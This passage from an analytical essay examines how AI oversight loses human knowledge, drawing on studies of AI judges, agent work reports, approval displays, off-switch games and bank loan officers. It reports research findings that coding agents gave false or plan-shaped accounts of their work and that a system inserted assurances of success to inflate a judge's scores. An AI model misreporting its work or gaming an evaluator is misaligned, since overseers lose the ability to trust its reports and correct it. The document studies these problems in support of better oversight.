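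Whether an AI judge is a good substitute depends on whom it replaces. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) found that one AI judge's scores for summaries correlated at 0.55 with experts' ratings and at 0.04 with crowdworkers'. A panel of three experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that on three of four criteria, AI judges agreed with experts far more than crowdworkers did. A developer may therefore get better labels by replacing hurried crowdworkers with an AI judge. But replacing the engineer in the smaller office removes the only person in the process who knew about the customer.

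Adding more AI judges may not restore what a dissenting person knew. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners split two to one over certain answers in Thailand's bar exam, and 22 of 26 AI judges agreed with the majority. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used AI judges to label the data for a legal reward model and found that changing the judge reversed only 1.2 percent of the preferences. That consistency is useful, but it means a second AI judge seldom produces a different preference.

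The usual test of AI judges can hide the problem because it compares them with pooled human labels, which leave out the minority's view. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that this comparison often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass people on the cases where people disagree.

People and AI judges also differ on safety. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared them on conversations between customers and a telephone company's voice agent. People recorded far more safety events, and their scores on two safety measures were more than three times the AI judges' scores. The comparison doesn't establish who was right, but if the people were, a developer that switched to AI judges would miss most of these events.

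### What an approver sees

Once an agent is at work, a person often approves or reviews its actions from a summary. An engineer may know that a database labelled "test" holds live data, but she won't realize that this matters if she reads only that the agent "removed unused databases".

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,115 real programming sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, reports mentioned 9.4 percent of the actions. Most actions are routine and a report that listed them all would be useless, so this figure is less worrying than it sounds. A more worrying finding is that when agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than what they had done. One report stated that all tests had passed, although the log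 contained no test runs.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the omissions with 4,799 questions about the state of agents' work on 37 programming tasks. A language model tried to answer them from different records.

| Source of the answer | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
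| The full record of the work | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |

In one task, the agent had noticed that changing a password could, under certain conditions, make the site crash for a user on a second device, but its reports didn't explain those conditions. The gap between reports and the full record was nearly as large (36 percentage points) for questions that two AI models judged relevant to supervision.

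Reports often mentioned a fact with too little detail to be useful, which accounted for more of the gap than leaving facts out entirely. When Xu and colleagues had a model with access to the full record rewrite the reports at the same length, the rewrites recovered only about 8 points of the gap. An approver therefore needs more text or a way to ask questions, as well as better writing.

Some reports are wrong as well as incomplete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of 435 reports. The agents' logs usually contained enough information to catch these claims. A detector that compared reports with earlier logs scored 93 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy.

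*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the display of an agent's request affects whether people approve it. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

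| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further improvement from arranging it better could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range for the adjusted difference runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. As in Anthropic's study of paid testers, the researchers set up the situations, so no reviewer had private knowledge to add.

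### How much of the loss is avoidable

An AI pipeline can keep far more information than any credit form did. The Argentine loan officers had to fit what they knew into 18 grades. An AI company can store the whole conversation, every command the agent ran and a comment in the rater's own words. A language model can then read all of it. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that assistants could also remember a user's context from past conversations.

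Storing information doesn't ensure that a model will use it in the right cases. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people judged about 20 percent of the stored facts about a user relevant to a given request, while AI judges picked 40 to 60 percent. An assistant that has stored a warning about the live database might apply it to every database in the company.

A pipeline can also be right to discard some of what raters contribute. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often make up an opinion on the spot. In the study, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings of AI systems reflect their expectations more than the systems' performance.

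It is hard to discard noise without also discarding rare knowledge. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge agreed with the group's average rating more closely than 29 of 36 individuals did. This is a good result if people differ from the average because they are careless. But an engineer who knows about the customer would also differ from the average, and the ratings alone don't show whether a difference comes from carelessness or knowledge.

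Keeping each rater's name beside their ratings is of limited help. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), models that predict individual raters' opinions did best for people who usually agreed with everyone else, and having more ratings from a person didn't clearly help. A note about the live data explains why the engineer tends to disagree, which a name alone can't do, and it would still be useful to a model if someone else did the rating. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of how people in different cultures would share out humanitarian aid, similarly uses recorded facts about the context instead of averaging over it.

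Most of the loss therefore looks like a design choice. Developers already know which instructions each rater had, who gave each rating and what the agent executed, so keeping these facts takes little besides storage and attention to privacy. Zhang and colleagues, for example, published the individual ratings behind datasets that had originally included only combined ratings. Reasons are harder to collect because raters have to spend time giving them, and a setting is recorded only if someone asks about it or volunteers it.

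Scores, rubrics and short reports are better at capturing what many people know and can state in advance, so a developer who relies on them will repeatedly lose the exceptions that only a few people know. No study has followed the same judgments through every step, so nobody knows how much is lost in total.

### When raters stop looking closely

A pipeline that preserved everything raters learned would still depend on them to investigate. We can only infer how a reward model would change if they stopped investigating, but part of that change is easy to calculate with the Bradley-Terry formula.

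Suppose raters compare two reports on an agent's work. The honest report admits that a test failed, and the polished one omits the failure and reads better. Raters who check the log pick the honest report 90 percent of the time. The table compares two cases for raters who don't check. In the first they pick at random, and in the second they pick the polished report 95 percent of the time. The score gap is the honest report's score minus the polished one's.

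| Raters who don't check | Score gap if they pick at random | Score gap if they favour polish |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 1.39 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| 75% | 0.41 | −1.03 |
| 100% | 0 | −2.94 |

Random carelessness weakens the signal, but the reward model still scores honesty higher as long as some raters check, and more data makes up for the noise. If the raters who don't check all use the same shortcut, the reward model starts to score dishonesty higher once they make up about 47 percent of raters, and the developer then trains its agent to hide failed tests.

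Agreement between raters would be a poor warning that they had stopped checking and begun to favour polish. Two raters who both check would agree 82 percent of the time, and two who both favour polish about 90 percent. A developer that treated agreement as a sign of quality might conclude that its ratings had improved.

Some evidence suggests that approval can stop tracking results in this way. *GAUGE* (2026) examined conversations in which AI agents handled tasks for simulated customers. Two AI judges closely reproduced human ratings of satisfaction, but the agent had failed at the task in 57.5 percent of the conversations rated satisfactory, about the same share as in the whole sample. A reward model trained on such ratings could predict them well while giving almost no indication of whether the agent had done its job. Training can also teach a system to exploit a judge that doesn't check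 its claims. Yang and colleagues cite a system that learned to insert assurances of success into its output, which raised its scores but not its accuracy.

A reward model trained while raters still checked answers would not change when they stopped checking, and it might keep working for answers like those it was trained on. It could get worse when the developer updates it with new ratings. After the failures that Rajan and colleagues studied, mortgage lenders could at least refit their models to actual defaults. A reward model trained only on raters' opinions can't be corrected this way, so each update would fit it more closely to careless ratings.

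## Combining a person's private information with a model's judgment

Suppose the software company's pipeline now keeps everything its engineers report. The company still has to decide when an AI agent should stop and ask an engineer, and how to weigh her answer when it conflicts with the agent's assessment.

### What asking is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of the first decision. A robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for a person's answer, or switch itself off. Its sole goal is to do what is best for the person, but only she knows whether the action would help or harm her. The model was meant to show when a machine has a reason not to disable its off switch. The same calculation gives the value of asking anyone who knows something a machine doesn't.

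Say the agent is considering deleting the database labelled "test". Deleting it is worth +10 if it is a disused copy and −20 if it holds a customer's live data. From what the agent can see, the chance that it is a disused copy is 70 percent. Its three options are then worth:

- deleting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- doing nothing: 0
- asking an engineer who knows: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Asking the engineer adds 6 to the best the agent could do alone, because the engineer stops the deletion in the 30 percent of cases where it would do harm.

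Her answer is valuable only if it depends on the facts. If she approved everything, asking would yield 1, the same as deleting without asking. If she tossed a coin, it would yield 0.5, which is worse. Anthropic's paid testers refused about 14 percent of dangerous commands. An engineer who refused harmful deletions at that rate and approved every harmless one would raise the result only to about 1.8.

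Now suppose she is wrong at a rate e, whichever case holds. Asking her yields

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46 percent. She has to do just slightly better than a coin toss, but only because the agent is so unsure. The table shows how the standard rises as the agent becomes more confident.

| Chance that deleting is harmless | Value of deleting at once | Value of asking someone who never errs | Asking pays if she errs less than |
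|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Once the agent has the engineer's information, it gains nothing by asking her. It can delete the disused copies and spare the live data by itself, which yields 7 on average. Asking her would only lower that average by 13e. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because only the car has the information to decide what it should do.

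They also assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which makes asking more valuable. An engineer who refuses 27 percent of harmless deletions and approves 12 percent of harmful ones is wrong 22.5 percent of the time. Asking her yields 4.4, compared with 4.1 if she erred at that same rate in both cases.

These results assume the agent's probabilities are correct. If it puts the chance that a deletion is harmless at 99 percent when the true figure is 70, it will skip a question worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. The game also ignores the burden that questions place on the engineer. Each one takes her time, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated, so a question about one deletion can make her answer to the next one worse.

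### When each side sees only part of the situation

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters, but in practice an engineer may know about the live data without having read the agent's code. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the game so that the person and the machine each see only part of the situation.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works properly on only one of the two, and only the agent knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0.

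| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user has to answer without knowing which code it has. She refuses on the old system, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on the new system, where it is worth +2. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

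The agent can do better by running old-system code without asking and asking only about new-system code, which gives an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Old-system code does little damage on the wrong computer, but a user who can't tell it from the more dangerous new-system code would refuse it even where it works. So an agent that shares the user's goals sometimes does better by not asking her, even if she is perfectly rational.

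Garber and colleagues prove that this problem disappears when one side knows everything relevant that the other knows. That side can then make the decision alone, even if neither side knows the whole situation. The problem also disappears if one side can tell the other everything it has seen. In the example, the agent could state which code it has. The user would then approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average payoff would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

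Partial improvements have less predictable effects. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the user see her full version number instead of only its first digit raises the best possible payoff from 1 to 1.33. But the agent, which used to ask about both kinds of code, now does best by running one kind without asking, because the user would approve both kinds on version 1.1, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Garber and colleagues also show that loosening the limit on the agent's messages, without removing it, can make the agent ask less often. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses what people know.

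All of this assumes that the agent and the user want the same thing, which a company can't take for granted. In the example, an agent that must always ask does worse than the best policy by 0.75 per case. Some companies would gladly accept that loss to guard against an agent that skips questions for worse reasons. An agent that always asks and also describes its code truthfully achieves the best result while leaving the decision to the user. In this example, a more informative request is therefore worth more than a clever rule about when to ask, though the company has to check that the description is true.

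### Averaging away what a person knows

Both games assume that people know how to use their information. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to average their own forecast with the algorithm's and make a systematic mistake in doing so: they give the algorithm's forecast about the same weight whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

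Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 units next month. The manager knows that a customer has phoned in an extra order for 40, which isn't in the algorithm's data, so the right forecast is 140. She reads the sales history less well than the algorithm does and would have expected 90 without the order, so her forecast is 130. If she averages her forecast with the algorithm's, she predicts 115, which is 25 too low.

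The following month there is no extra order. The algorithm again predicts 100, she expects 90, and she settles on 95. This time she had nothing to add and should have kept the algorithm's number, whereas the month before, when she knew about the extra order, she should have moved further from it.

A different weight wouldn't solve this. Let w be the weight on her own forecast, k the size of the order only she knows about, and r her misreading of the sales history, which is −10 here. If the algorithm makes the best use of its own data, then

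error in the final forecast = w × r − (1 − w) × k

With w = 0.5, this is −5 − 20 = −25 in the first month and −5 in the second. She needs a weight of 1 to pass on the whole order, but that weight also passes on her whole misreading.

In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to predict demand for 20 products and showed them an algorithm's predictions. Participants leaned towards giving the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

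### Asking only for the adjustment

The manager's misreading affects the forecast because she was asked for a complete one. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking instead how much the algorithm's prediction should change to account for information the algorithm doesn't use. She would answer 40 in the first month and 0 in the second, so the forecasts would be 140 and 100, and her opinion of the sales history would not affect them.

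A company could try to get the same result by collecting her full forecasts and correcting them statistically, which works if she is consistent. If she always reads the sales history as 90 instead of 100, a forecast of 130 must mean an extra order of 40. But if her reading varies from 70 to 110, the same forecast could mean an extra order of anywhere from 20 to 60. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that this random error makes her adjustment more useful than her full forecast, and that the advantage disappears if she is perfectly consistent. The advantage also shrinks if she judges her private information erratically, for example because she can't remember how big the order was. Their experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

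A person can make a good adjustment only if they know what the algorithm already uses. If a colleague entered the phone order into the system that morning, the algorithm's forecast of 140 already includes it, and a manager who adds another 40 will predict 180. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which data the algorithm used, and prediction error fell by 25 percent. In a third, they steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34 percent.

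*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information and gets a recommendation from an AI. In the model, the AI's benefit depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. For example, suppose a request is equally likely to be harmful or harmless before anyone checks it. An automatic checker and an engineer then read the same suspicious line in a log, and each concludes that the request is four times as likely to be harmful as harmless. If their evidence were independent, the combined odds of harm would be 16 to 1, or 94 percent. Because they read the same line, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Combining their conclusions as if they were independent would count that line twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

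Costello and colleagues' slider came close to this method, since it let suppliers adjust a recommended credit limit when they had private information about a customer. The method would also help in overseeing AI, though this is an inference. Overseers are usually asked whether to approve or refuse a request. An engineer's refusal mixes what she knows about the database with her general opinion of the agent, and the checker may judge the agent better than she does. The company could instead ask her whether she knows anything that isn't in the request or the logs.

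Suppose the checker estimates a 5 percent risk that a deletion is harmful, which is odds of 1 to 19, and the engineer replies that a colleague moved live data into the database last week. If engineers make such reports 100 times as often before harmful deletions as before harmless ones, the odds become 100 to 19, a risk of 84 percent. But people are unlikely to guess that ratio well, and a company that has seen few harmful deletions can't estimate it from past cases. A language model could instead reassess the request with the engineer's fact added, so she would only have to supply the fact.

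Asking only for adjustments also discards the person's reading of the shared evidence, which is a mistake when that reading is better than the model's or catches the model's errors. The loan officers in Lu's experiment improved on an algorithm by noticing that its reasons contradicted one another, and asking them only for private information would have missed those corrections. An engineer who is uneasy but can't say why may also answer that she knows nothing new.

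### Choosing which facts to show

An algorithm can also pick out a few facts about each case and leave the judgment to the person, who then has no forecast to average with her own. Guo and Spiess (2026) study such algorithms in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. They argue that people can check these facts and combine them with what they know privately, which is harder to do with a bare recommendation.

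Which facts are best to show a person depends on how that person interprets the selection. Guo and Spiess call readers naive if they take each fact at face value and fill in the rest with a best guess. Sophisticated readers also consider why the algorithm chose those facts. If a summary of a job application doesn't mention the candidate's degree, a sophisticated manager may infer that the degree is unremarkable. Choosing facts for sophisticated readers can be computationally intractable, and a selection designed for them can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

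Highlighting whatever is surprising about a case works well for naive readers, who assume that everything else is ordinary and are mostly right. Guo and Spiess tested this in a simulation based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, with 44 facts about each. When the algorithm could show up to ten facts, choosing them separately for each home cut the simulated reader's loss by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. Showing ten well-chosen facts also worked better than showing all 43 facts other than the price, because some true facts moved the reader's estimate in the wrong direction.

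The simulated readers knew how housing facts usually go together, which real readers may not, and they had no private information. Guo and Spiess discuss private information only as an extension of their model. Still, the idea is easy to apply to the engineer. A standard display might always show the database's name, its size and the agent's proposed command. A display designed to highlight surprising facts would show that somebody wrote to this "test" database this morning, which might remind her of what her colleague did.

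Highlighting also gives the algorithm power over what the person considers. An algorithm with goals different from hers could mislead her by leaving out the fact that matters, even if every fact it shows is true.

### Three tests on AI oversight tasks

Three recent studies tested whether people and AI together can judge AI systems' work, or similar material, better than either alone. Rishub Jain, a researcher formerly at Google DeepMind, worked on all of them, so they have similar methods. Each recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants.

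The earliest study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tested how well an AI fact-checker and 475 human raters could judge whether sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. The fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed. The fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time. The human raters were right 75.1 percent of the time individually and 80.6 percent by majority vote.

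Jain and colleagues then used the human vote wherever the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower. On these 280 sentences, 15 percent of the total, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Using the human vote for them raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3 percent. The researchers picked the 62 percent cutoff because it worked well on the same sentences used to measure the gain, so the gain on new ones might be a little smaller.

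They also tried nine ways of giving raters the AI's help on the difficult sentences. Only showing its search results and the passages it had quoted, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy. This helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right, but worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The result fits Guo and Spiess's argument for showing facts.

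When raters saw the quoted evidence, the combined accuracy was 91.3 percent. Some of that increase may come from practice, because the assisted ratings came later and many raters could have taken part before. In a further round, individual unassisted raters were right 82.7 percent of the time, and combining their votes with the AI's raised accuracy to 90.3 percent. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

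The gain almost disappeared in a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 items that tested expert knowledge, fact-checking, reading long documents and detecting deception. More than 420 people without special expertise and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the items. Xu and colleagues left out one set that the model had nearly mastered, used some of the other items to set rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, and tested those rules on the remaining 952.

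The model was right on 68.9 percent of these items and the human majority on 49.9 percent. The best rule for choosing between them was right on 69.3 percent, about four more items than the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them could have gained much more. But the model's confidence did little to identify these items, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance. When raters saw the model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. They did not become significantly better at catching the model's mistakes.

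*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the studies, used tasks closer to real oversight, such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents and detecting deceptive models. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Three people judged each item without help, three with one kind of AI help and three with another. The majority of the three unassisted raters was right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The table shows how often each was right on the same item.

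| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whom to trust would be right on 78 percent of items. Adding people could raise accuracy more than adding a second model, because Sonnet's mistakes overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's.

In practice, neither method of combining the two sources worked reliably. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even though they picked the rule that did best on the test items for each combination, these rules did 0.3 points worse on average than the better of the two sources alone.

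AI help also made people agree with the model's mistakes. In one method, raters saw three candidate answers with reasons, in random order, and their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about, and raters' accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. Overall accuracy hardly changed under either method, because raters did better on questions the models got right. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons may not isolate the effect of the help itself. On detailed unsafe plans, however, accuracy fell from 89.7 percent without help to 81.2 and 84.9 percent with the two methods, which is worrying for anyone who relies on people as a safeguard.

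### Different mistakes or private information?

In all three studies, people and models judged the same material. Jain's raters and the AI fact-checker both searched the public web for evidence about the same sentences. Xu's raters answered the same questions as the model, and Shi's raters saw the same plans and conversations as the model. None of the raters had private information, such as what a lender learns over nine years with a borrower or what an overseer learns from a colleague who moved a customer's data. The studies therefore measure how far people and models make different mistakes, and they provide very little evidence about private information.

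The nearest exception is in Shi and colleagues' study, which included 1,227 questions about different cultures. A rater might have answered some of them from personal experience, but the questions had standard answers that a model could also have learned. Xu and colleagues found that people were better at recognising signs of everyday fraud or manipulation, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. This is a difference in skill that a better model could close.

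The weak results therefore don't show that people with private information have little to add. But they do suggest that showing these people the model's answer could lead them to drop a correct objection, and that using the model's confidence to decide when to consult them could leave them out.

The second problem is probably worse for private information than for ordinary mistakes. A model may at least have low confidence in its answer about a difficult document. But if all the evidence available to the agent suggests that the database is a disused copy, the agent may be 99 percent confident that deleting it is safe. Even if the agent is right in 99 out of 100 such cases, its confidence will be just as high in the exception, because only the engineer knows the fact that sets that case apart.

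A better test would give raters a relevant fact that the model doesn't have, much as workers at the Colorado child-protection agency had information from the hotline call that its algorithm lacked. It would then compare three ways of using what the raters know: letting them decide, averaging their answer with the model's, and asking them only to adjust the model's answer. Researchers would also need to vary whether raters saw the model's answer first.

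A company could use past cases instead of the model's confidence to decide when its agent should ask a human. Alur and colleagues use human judgment to separate cases that look the same to an algorithm. The company could take requests that its checker had rated equally safe, have engineers judge them, and run them on a copy of its systems to see which caused harm. If the engineers' refusals distinguished harmful requests from safe ones in one group, such as deletions of shared databases, the agent should ask about such requests even when the checker is confident. In groups where the refusals did not help predict harm, the agent could stop asking and save the engineers' attention for the others.

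## Organising oversight so that people keep gathering and reporting

A company can ask the right engineer the right question and still learn nothing, because she has stopped gathering information or because she withholds an answer that would make her look bad. Banks have had both problems with loan officers. Some have changed who is responsible for a judgment, who reviews it later or when a score appears, and economists have measured the effects.

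### One name on each rating

Until 2002, loan officers at a large state-owned bank in China rated borrowers as a group, so no one person answered for a bad rating. China had just joined the World Trade Organization and the bank expected foreign competition, so it began requiring one officer to sign each rating. It could hold that officer liable for a bad loan based on an inaccurate rating. A committee led by the branch president still made the final decision. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) compared 3,665 loans from before the reform with 33,996 from 2004 to 2006.

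The ratings ran from 1 for the riskiest borrowers to 8 for the safest. The table shows the share of loans that borrowers repaid in full and on time. It leaves out the two lowest ratings, which officers hardly used before the reform.

| Rating | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57.7% | 72.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 49.3% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| 7 | 56.1% | 95.2% |
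| 8 | 61.7% | 100% |

The old ratings were nearly useless. Firms that had defaulted in the previous year even got slightly better ratings than similar firms that hadn't. The economy improved between the two periods, which may explain why repayment rose at every rating but doesn't easily explain why the ratings began to separate good borrowers from bad ones.

After the reform, interest rates also became a better predictor of default. Because the bank could base those rates on anything its staff knew, this suggests that officers had learned more about borrowers, not just put more of what they already knew into the ratings. Officers had promotion to gain as well as something to fear. Among 299 officers, those whose share of repaid loans was 20 percentage points higher were about 23 percentage points more likely to be promoted.

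A likely drawback of the reform was that officers became more cautious. They gave the top rating to 10.6 percent of loans before the reform and 1.5 percent afterwards, although borrowers' finances looked better on average. Some of the drop was probably due to more honest rating, because the old ratings were inflated, but officers who fear blame also have a reason to avoid giving top ratings. The bank changed the rule everywhere at once, so Qian and colleagues had no unaffected branches for comparison.

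The officers did all this without getting the final say, so a personal record seems to offset some of the discouragement that Aghion and Tirole predict. In AI oversight, an engineer could sign an estimate of how likely a request is to do harm, and the company could later compare her estimates with what happened. No published trial seems to have tested this with people who oversee AI agents. The closest case is the Chinese lender that began judging its officers partly on defaults, with mixed results.

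### The prospect of a successor

A loan officer who recommended a loan has a reason to keep quiet when the borrower gets into trouble. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) studied this at a large multinational bank in Argentina. Its officers recommended loans to small and medium-sized firms and rated those firms every month. The bank's policy was to give each firm a new officer after about three years.

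A simplified version of their model shows why that might help. Suppose half of all officers are skilled. A skilled officer's loans turn out well 70 percent of the time and an unskilled officer's 30 percent. When a loan is going bad, a skilled officer notices 65 percent of the time and an unskilled one 35 percent. The bank can't observe skill, so it has to estimate it from what it hears. If an officer reports trouble, the chance that she is skilled is

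(0.3 × 0.65) / (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.35) = 44 percent

The table gives the same estimate for the other cases, assuming the bank expects officers to report any trouble they notice.

| What the bank hears | Chance that the officer is skilled |
|---|---|
| She reports trouble | 44% |
| She reports nothing and keeps the borrower | 52% |
| She reports nothing, and her successor reports trouble | 19% |
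| She reports nothing, and neither does her successor | 59% |

An officer who has noticed trouble and expects to keep the borrower is better off staying quiet. If a successor will take over and has an even chance of noticing it too, staying quiet leaves her with 39 percent on average, so she is better off reporting it.

The real officers behaved much like this. Over their first two years with a firm, their ratings grew less accurate and more optimistic relative to other banks' ratings of the same firm. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, the safest rating, after allowing for other banks' opinions. By the end of the third year, when a move was close, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The same pattern appeared among officers who ended up keeping their borrowers, so the prospect of a successor was enough to produce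 it. Ratings that the bank's software calculated from accounts and payment records showed no such pattern.

Officers had good reason to worry about their careers. One who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15 percent fewer firms, and the drop was two to four times as large if a successor exposed the problem instead.

Rotation can also make officers careless. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied a state-owned Indian bank whose officers moved to another branch after about three years. The officers lent to farmers who kept no accounts and repaid each crop loan in one sum after 12 months, so a loan made late in an officer's term came due under the next officer. Loans from the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10 percent more likely to default than earlier loans, and those from the last month were 22 percent more likely.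 With so few records, the bank couldn't tell whether the old officer had chosen badly or the new one had failed to collect.

These loans did worse even when the expected move never happened, so losing touch with the farmers doesn't seem to be the reason. Yet officers near the end of their terms became less willing to lend to farmers with a recent default, which a successor could easily look up. Expecting to move made them more careful about facts others could check and less careful about the rest.

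An engineer who recommended an AI agent and then reviews its work is in a similar position to the Argentine officers because every fault she reports counts against her recommendation. Her company could give the job to a colleague after a fixed term, but it would lose whatever she knows about its databases. It might do better to leave her in place and have a colleague reread a random sample of her approvals. The Argentine result suggests that the prospect of a second look could be enough to make her report faults, and the Indian result suggests that this will work only where the colleague can judge her approvals from the log. Nobody seems to have published a test of either arrangement in AI oversight.

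### A score the committee knows is coming

BancaMia, a Colombian bank, makes small loans to firms without audited accounts. A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists spends about five minutes on each application. If the committee can't decide, it sends the officer back for more information or passes the application to a regional manager, whose basic salary is four to eight times a loan officer's.

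Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran a randomised trial in eight of the bank's branches. They introduced a credit score calculated from what was already in the file, so it contained no new facts about the borrower. For each of 1,421 applications, a random draw determined what the committee would do:

- decide without a score
- decide with the score in front of it
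- make a provisional decision, then see the score and decide finally.

Committees without a score reached a decision on 89 percent of applications. Scores raised that by 4.6 percentage points, which removed about two-fifths of the undecided cases. Scores also roughly halved referrals to regional managers. Committees with scores took more care, spending about 46 seconds longer on each application, whereas Dell'Acqua's recruiters took less care when they had better advice.

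Some committees made a provisional decision before seeing the score. About three-quarters of their gain was already present at that stage, and they almost never changed their minds after seeing the score. When they made the provisional decision, they knew no more about the borrower than a committee without a score. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score worked mainly by giving members a reason to use what they already knew. They can't say exactly what the reason was, since nobody's pay depended on the score. Members may have wanted to look like good judges, or felt safer deciding when a score would be available to support their decision. It may also be easier to commit to a decision that isn't binding, although the committees hardly ever changed theirs.

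Making more decisions doesn't necessarily mean making better ones, and default rates within the trial didn't change significantly. Defaults were 1.2 points lower and returns 1.5 points higher than at similar branches outside the trial, but both differences were only marginally significant. The advantage of applications with a score over those without one also disappeared by the third month, apparently because committees had learned to guess the score from the file. The trial may therefore understate the score's effect.

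The equivalent in AI oversight is for an approver to record her own judgment, knowing that she will see the AI's assessment next. Laboratory studies of advice often use this order, but no published trial seems to have tested whether it makes people examine an AI agent's requests more carefully. The added burden would be small if it resembled Colombia's, at under a minute per case plus the price of the model.

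### When officers change the numbers

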